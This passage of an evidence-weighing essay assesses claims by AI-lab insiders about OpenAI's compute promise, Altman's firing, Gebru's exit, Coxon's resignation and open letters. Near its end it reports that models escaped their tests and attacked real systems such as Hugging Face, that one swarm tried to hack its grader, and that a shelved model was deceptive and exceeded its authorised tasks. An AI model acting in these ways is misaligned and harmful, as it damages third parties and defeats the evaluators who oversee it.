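In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage it was providing. NDTV (2024) reported that the company said it would keep the promise, and that Altman posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", which is broader than what OpenAI had promised. In 2023 it had described Superalignment's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so compute for that existing work should not count toward the 20%.

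Several colleagues confirmed Leike's own claim that his team struggled for compute, although all of them knew the problem from the team's side. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise is only partly confirmed. Superalignment got a small fraction of the promised 20% and ceased to exist within a year, but OpenAI has until July 2027 to spend the rest on the same problem elsewhere in the company. Its allocation records would show how much it has spent so far.

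### What the former directors said about Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned in less than a week, after employees signed a letter calling for him to be reinstated. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

The following May, Toner gave examples on a podcast. According to PYMNTS, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out after she co-wrote a paper that portrayed rival Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024).

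Toner's claim about ChatGPT is confirmed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported testimony from Shivon Zilis, another former director, that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reason to help his case. Toner had no such tie to Musk and had said the same thing two years earlier.

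The charge about safety processes is harder to assess because Toner did not say what Altman had got wrong. The closest check is Murati's sworn testimony in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. She then asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Both outlets were describing the same deposition, so their reports provide only one witness's account.

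Murati knew firsthand that Altman and Kwon had told her different things, but not whether Altman had lied or had misunderstood Kwon. Messages between the two men would be better evidence of that than her opinion. She was also describing what Altman told an executive, while Toner was talking about what he told the board, so Murati's account partly confirms Toner's claim.

Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. This may be the same episode. Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyers' expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that the lawyers could prove their version, so his opinion isn't evidence that it happened.

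Toner's remaining charges are unresolved. OpenAI has said owning the startup fund gave Altman no financial interest in it, but that does not establish whether he told the directors he owned it. Toner also said Altman told lies about her, but she did not specify them on the podcast.

#### Where the evidence of a pattern came from

More broadly, the directors said Altman could not be trusted. Toner testified by video that the board fired him over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

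Sutskever put the accusation in writing before the board fired Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he prepared the 52-page memo at the board's request after gathering evidence for about a year. The directors therefore cannot have invented the complaint afterward to justify the firing.

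Murati told the court much the same. She said that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her.

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati did not reach the same conclusion independently. Toner said that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. Sutskever had been discussing Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, he testified that most or all of the screenshots he put in the memo had come from Murati. Much of what persuaded the directors may therefore have come from her.

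Dario Amodei's notes are more independent, because he left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the firing. According to the New Yorker, he found that a deal with Microsoft contained a new provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other companies. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The contract could show whether the provision was there, but not what Altman said about it. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so he too has an interest in the dispute.

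Farrow and Marantz drew on Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos, and found no "smoking gun" in either. Both sets of documents describe many small deceptions by Altman, such as offering the same job to two people, and any one of these might have an innocent explanation. Sworn testimony partly confirms the claim of a pattern, since several witnesses said that Altman misled them or told people contradictory things, but calling this a pattern of lying requires a judgment about his intentions.

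Even official minutes may not settle such claims, as a dispute about an OpenAI board vote shows. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit arm, the director Holden Karnofsky objected. The New Yorker cites notes from the time showing that he voted against the plan, and reports that someone recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded by producing the minutes, which record an abstention, and said that several employees remember him abstaining. The minutes can't refute the accusation that they are wrong. The employees' recollections are stronger evidence, though they conflict with the notes.

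### Altman's defense, the law firm's review and the verdict

Altman denied the accusations under oath, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His lawyers could also point to his critics' actions in 2023. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing and signed the letter asking for Altman's return. Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully.

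Neither Sutskever nor Murati withdrew the factual claims. Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati said she had feared it would blow up completely. They could have thought Altman dishonest and still preferred his return to the company's collapse. Their support for him is better evidence against the board's decision than against its account of his behavior. Both have since founded AI companies that compete with his.

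After Altman returned, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024 the company published a short summary of the findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion.

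These findings do not clear Altman of dishonesty. Even if the board did not have to fire him, Toner could still be right about particular statements, and the loss of trust fits her account. The findings are clearer evidence against the claim that the board fired Altman over a dangerous product.

Outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusions, because OpenAI did not release a full report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received the lawyers' findings orally. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

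The verdict in Musk's lawsuit does not show whether the insiders' claims were accurate. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

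Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled Toner's claims. OpenAI argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plan and wanted control of the company, as RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported. Jurors could have accepted that argument while believing all of Murati's testimony, or found that the restructuring broke the law even if they trusted Altman.

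### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Nobody disputes that the insiders in the OpenAI cases left. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced that Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned.

The dispute began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a research paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and others that warned about the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions, including that the company tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would work out a date to leave if it refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to her message urging colleagues to stop putting effort into the company's diversity programs.

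Both sides broadly agree that Gebru offered to leave at some later date if Google refused her conditions, and that Google ended her employment at once. Her claim that she was fired is partly confirmed. Google's claim that she resigned has about as much support, because she had raised the possibility of leaving, though not so soon.

Google's review of the paper was also in dispute. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Gebru's colleagues answered that the company did not normally enforce the two-week rule and that nearly half of papers arrived with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive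 material, never for the quality of the literature review.

Dean may have been right about the late submission, but if her colleagues' figure is accurate, lateness alone doesn't explain why Google treated this paper differently. Later that month Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told at least some authors to "strike a positive tone". The report supports Gebru's view that the company was vetting research for more than scholarly quality.

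None of this shows why managers objected to her paper in particular. They may have wanted to protect a profitable technology, or may have thought the paper one-sided. Outside reviewers accepted the paper for an academic conference, which published it in March 2021, but they were not judging whether Google should put its name to it. Google investigated Gebru's departure and changed some procedures in February 2021, but it did not publish the findings.

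## AI labs: warnings about danger and judgments of safety culture

Records could in principle settle the disputes over GPT-4 in India and OpenAI's computing power, but many people who leave AI labs make claims that records can't settle. They warn that the technology may escape human control, or say their employer is not careful enough. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 is an extreme case. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", but in the passage Gizmodo quotes he named only AI and bioweapons.

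Outsiders can check more in other warnings, which usually combine a forecast with statements about what colleagues think and what the company is doing now.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a large AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and a self-improving system would help build its own successors.

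Coxon had little experience of Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reported that he had been there just four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives a July starting date, which would mean about two months, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Coxon knew OpenAI much better, and his research was on pretraining rather than safety.

#### What AI researchers believe

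Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Those people know best what they believe, and some of them replied almost at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes two who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

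Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Coxon told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up around twice a week in any part of the company (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

These replies confirm that the belief is common among Anthropic's safety researchers, but they don't confirm Coxon's deadline. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, several years past the end of this decade, and "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Coxon also said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the people building AI share this fear.

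The belief extends beyond the two companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers as routinely debating and calculating the odds of extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% for a question specifically about humans losing control of AI and this causing such a disaster. The second number should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different random groups answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that these estimates are rough.

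In another post that paddo reproduces, Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly supported this when he said, in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. But Coxon also told Axios that serious industry leaders were "on record" about the potential for extinction, which would leave them less to hide. The claim is partly confirmed, and further confirmation would require private messages or testimony.

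By October, Anthropic was listing the end of humanity among its risk factors for investors, according to a headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* archive. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry is weak evidence of what executives fear.

#### Whether the companies are racing

"Racing" is a judgment, but it also implies that each company is building more capable models and hurrying because of the others. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

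Amodei conceded much of this four days after Coxon's posts, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He runs one of the two companies Coxon accused, so his admission is good evidence that they are moving toward self-improving AI under competitive pressure.

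Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ..." Someone who read only his first post might have assumed that he had seen managers skip a safety check. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* had already pointed out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

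His statement makes him more credible because it weakened his own case. It is less useful as evidence about Anthropic, since a pretraining researcher in his first few months could easily miss a shortened review on another team. The claim that the companies are racing is partly confirmed. His view that it is irresponsible to build superintelligence under these conditions, even if everyone follows the procedures, is a judgment.

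#### The forecast of extinction

The forecast is unresolved, and waiting will do little to settle it. Nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the reader's confidence in the first researcher should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99)).

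In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it, rather than being a fixed probability. If companies slow down because of warnings like Coxon's and no disaster happens, the warnings may have prevented one or may never have been necessary.

Forecasts that a specific event will happen soon are easier to check. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. If Newport remembers correctly, that forecast was wrong, because three years later Amodei was describing self-improvement as only starting.

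In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027, tests of what AI agents can do should give some idea of whether he was right.

### Why colleagues' agreement does not make a forecast true

Hubinger is an Anthropic researcher who fears extinction, so his reply is direct evidence that Anthropic researchers fear it. His reply is much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. On that question, his opinion adds something only if it rests on information or reasoning that Coxon did not already have.

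People at the same lab read the same internal reports and discuss the same experiments, and some applied for the job because they were already worried. Three months after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that biases become particularly hard to recognize when intelligent, well-intentioned people share them.

If *n* people make equally good estimates and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then by a standard formula their average is about as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 colleagues are equivalent to about 1.25 independent people, so the other 99 add very little to the first. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 9. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be near zero within one company.

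Public agreement with a claim can also grow simply because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while Jan Leike's resignation thread in 2024 had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen in 2026 partly because it had turned against data centers, an issue unrelated to whether AI will escape control.

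Nor did anyone poll Anthropic's staff. Those who thought Coxon was wrong may have seen no reason to say so in public.

Hubinger and Marks gave evidence beyond their own fear. Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (ensuring that such a system does what people intend) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both are responsible for some of this work, and neither statement makes their employer look good. Other researchers can examine the methods too. The two statements are good evidence that the problem is unsolved, but they don't show how likely a disaster is.

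#### Blake Lemoine and Google's chatbot

Colleagues' disagreement with an employee's claim doesn't settle whether it is true. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post he believed the company's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. He published a transcript of conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him the following month. The company said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Most outside researchers also rejected his conclusion.

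The transcript was real, and Google disputed only Lemoine's interpretation of it. He and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but said they had not changed the chatbot's answers. They told LaMDA they assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It replied that it was, and called itself a person. Although it had no friends or family, it also listed spending time with them among the things that made it happy.

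Google had trained LaMDA on human dialogue, so it would probably have given answers like these whether or not it felt anything. The transcript confirms what the chatbot wrote but is very weak evidence that it was sentient. There is no accepted test for machine sentience, so that claim remains unresolved.

### Amodei's response and the critics

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." They disagreed mostly about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but Amodei's proposal to pace AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

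Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get access to each lab similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Coxon called the plan "a substantial step" toward the slowdown he wanted.

Critics questioned Amodei's commercial position more than his sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic could benefit from limits that also hold back its rivals, and from investors who believe that its product is extraordinarily powerful. These incentives are a good reason not to let Amodei write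 the rules alone, but they don't show that he is wrong about the danger.

Coxon insisted that the fears of AI's builders were "not a marketing stunt", and he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. A Fortune (2026) reporter complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban, but governments or companies would have to carry it out.

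Others suspected a coordinated campaign, because the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. Paddo attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo. The exclusive is harder to reconcile with Coxon's remark to ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response", though he may have meant only that he did not expect one. Neither the timing nor the remark affects what Hubinger and Marks said about their own beliefs.

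### Judgments of safety culture

A lab's safety culture can be better than its competitors' and still not good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". Former employees who seem to disagree about a company may be judging it by different standards.

#### David Robinson on OpenAI

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the fall of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable, and that his former colleagues, though smart and hardworking, were not taking as much care as he believed was needed.

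Robinson's standard is the nuclear industry, where operators plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. This standard makes his judgment easier to examine than a general complaint about culture, because outsiders could ask how many independent safeguards would have to fail before a model under test reached the internet, and who can stop a test. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These changes are consistent with Robinson's view that the earlier safeguards were too weak, but OpenAI did not concede that it had been careless.

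#### Shaya Zarkesh on Anthropic

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In a letter published on November 26, 2026, Zarkesh gave the company "a great deal of credit" for embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

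Two of the letter's claims concern specific policies. The first is that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. The February 2026 version of the company's published policy confirms this. The second is that Anthropic reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not keep business customers' exchanges with its models. Zarkesh presumably counts the reversal as a weakening of safety because stored exchanges can help a company detect misuse.

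Zarkesh attributes both changes to competitive pressure, an explanation that is partly confirmed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason for the first change, telling TIME that it made little sense to commit unilaterally while competitors pushed ahead. In the case of the second change, customers may have objected for reasons of privacy or law, and losing them would also have been a form of competitive pressure.

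The broader charge is that Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing frontier AI and pressuring OpenAI and Google. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on what those companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Zarkesh also says that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, since its case for building AI quickly rests on not trusting them to lead. Coxon had described to Axios what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The two accounts support each other, although Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's interview and after hundreds of conversations with people outside the company.

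#### Geoffrey Hinton on Google

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. When some readers took this as criticism of Google, he corrected them on Twitter, writing that he had left so that he would not have to consider how his warnings affected the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly".

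Timnit Gebru had left the same company two and a half years earlier with a much lower opinion of it. But she was objecting to how managers treated her and her research, while he was talking about the company's approach to a dangerous technology.

Hinton also told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. AI's progress since then fits his revised view better than his earlier one. Amodei writes that models could not act coherently as agents in 2023 but were attacking real computer systems by 2026. Neither Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe nor Hubinger's estimate can be judged yet.

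### The warnings and the events of 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from their tests and entered real computer systems without permission. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

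During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and that the incidents at Anthropic were similar but less severe.

These disclosures confirm that models sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for, and that both labs failed to contain them. They strongly support Marks's statement that researchers lack a reliable way to align AI. But Coxon, Marks and Robinson can't be credited with predicting the incidents, because they all spoke afterward and partly in response. Hinton gave his warning before the incidents but did not predict anything so specific. Amodei's view that a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe is an extrapolation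 from what happened.

The companies' reactions are evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A company that cared only about winning would probably not have paused. But the pause was short, and before the end of August OpenAI was training the more powerful model that Nolan describes.

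On September 28, the same week as Robinson's essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. The company's decision to give up a launch because of a safety test is the clearest evidence against the idea that it would release anything, and is hard to reconcile with Robinson's description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next".

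The decision conflicts less with his complaint about trial and error. OpenAI found the problem only after training the model, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage during testing, before anyone decides whether to release it. The failed tests also support the warning that labs cannot yet reliably make their models behave as intended.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Comparing the two models' results on the same alignment tests would show whether OpenAI had fixed the faults in those few weeks.

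## Open letters: what a list of signatures shows

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he and more than a thousand other people at AI companies signed an open letter that contained no accusations. In his resignation posts, however, he accused two companies of acting irresponsibly.

A company can dismiss one former employee as bitter or badly placed to know, but it's harder to dismiss hundreds of people, especially if most of them still work there. Signing together also spreads the risk of retaliation. But the drafters need wording that every signer will accept, which usually means leaving out detail. Readers can't tell from the list which signers saw what they are vouching for, or why each one signed.

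### The letter demanding Sam Altman's return

OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signers' main charge, that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI", was a judgment. They also claimed that the board had never given OpenAI's leaders any written evidence against Altman, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported, and that it had told those leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Both claims concern exchanges between the directors and a few executives, so most of the 747 signers were repeating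 what they had heard.

Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board at the time, later supported the claim about the mission, saying in his 2025 deposition that his fellow director Helen Toner had told the executives something to that effect. The claim about written evidence may be literally true, but it was misleading because it could have led an engineer who signed to think that nobody had written down a case against Altman. The board already had Sutskever's memo against Altman, with screenshots from Mira Murati, and both Sutskever and Murati signed the letter, Gulf News reported.

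The staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to close in early December and called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that it was back on once he returned. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* recounts that one employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

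A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff". Altman returned within days, so nobody had to carry it out, and it is not known how many would have.

Wccftech, also relaying Business Insider, reported that others felt pressure to sign. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". That is secondhand too, since McCauley was describing what others had told the board. The growing list would have added to the pressure. Silicon Republic reported that the published copy had 599 names when about 700 people had signed. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed, and a returning chief executive could have worked out who they were.

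Pressure to sign would have to be very strong to explain the whole result. Suppose everyone who wanted Altman back signed, along with a fraction *t* of everyone else. If a share *s* of all staff signed, the share who wanted him back is (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*). With *s* at 97%, that share is 94% if half of the others signed, and still 70% if nine in ten of them did.

The calculation does not show why people wanted him back. Sutskever said he signed to save the company, some wanted to protect their shares, and others presumably admired Altman. Some staff still had doubts after he returned. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. The letter is strong evidence that nearly all the staff wanted the board to reverse the firing, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Altman had been honest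 with the board.

### *A Right to Warn*

Far fewer people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* seven months later, 13 in all. Seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

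The signers described their working conditions rather than particular events, but several of their statements can be checked. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Twelve days earlier, Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) had reported that OpenAI pressed people who were leaving to sign such agreements or risk losing equity. The leaked documents confirm the claim for OpenAI, but they did not cover Google DeepMind, so the claim is unresolved for that company.

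The signers also claimed that AI companies hold much non-public information about their systems' risks, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry and reported that outsiders lacked information on subjects including safety practices and testing before release. A US executive order in force in June 2024 required developers of the largest models to report some safety test results to the federal government, but not to the public. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The signers' claim about obligations was correct for the United States in 2024, but it is now out of date because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies.

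The signers were also right to complain that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity while many AI risks are not yet regulated, since most of these laws cover only legal violations. But a lawyer who had never worked at an AI company could have established both this and the point about disclosure rules. Only the claim about confidentiality agreements depended much on the signers' inside knowledge.

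The rest of the letter is more general. The signers write that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." Most economists would accept that judgment about any industry, and it doesn't establish that a particular company avoided oversight. The signers also warn that loss of control of AI could lead to human extinction, a forecast that remains unresolved.

The letter described no specific incident, but on the day it came out, The New York Times published a claim by one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The claim has since been confirmed. Kokotajlo could make it in an interview without anyone else's agreement. To include it in the letter, he would have needed the approval of the twelve other signers, some of whom may have known nothing about the test.

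### *Pacing the Frontier*

Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signers on the first day. A copy of the list saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signers, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

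The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems largely do themselves. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

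This letter is a policy request, and company records could confirm or contradict little of it. The signers did not accuse anyone of skipping a test, misleading a regulator or ignoring a warning. The closest they came to a factual report was writing that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". That claim is confirmed, because the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who know what their companies believe. Anthropic had also disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

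Seventy signers had added personal comments by the first evening, and these show that people who signed the same text disagreed widely about slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Luke Bennett thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". At OpenAI, Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while its competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

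Observers nevertheless attributed a single view to all of them. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concluded that many lab employees were "terrified" of what might happen next. Each description fits only some of the comments. Thezvi also thought the drafters had been deliberately ambiguous, and approved of this because a request to "stop" would have lost many signatures.

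A few comments come closer to describing what happens inside the companies. Hadfield wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". He did not say what kind of safety work he meant, or whether any lab had given in to the pressure. If he described a specific instance, outsiders could check it, and his account would then be better evidence of company practice than the 1,134 signatures are.

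### Why signers are not independent witnesses

When two people separately write down what they remember, their agreement is evidence because they could have contradicted each other. Signers of a shared draft all endorse the same account, so if the drafters get a date wrong, a thousand people may sign the wrong date. The number of signers who saw an event themselves is therefore more useful for judging an open letter's factual claims about it than the total number of signers. For the OpenAI board's conversations in 2023, perhaps a dozen of the 747 signers had seen them firsthand.

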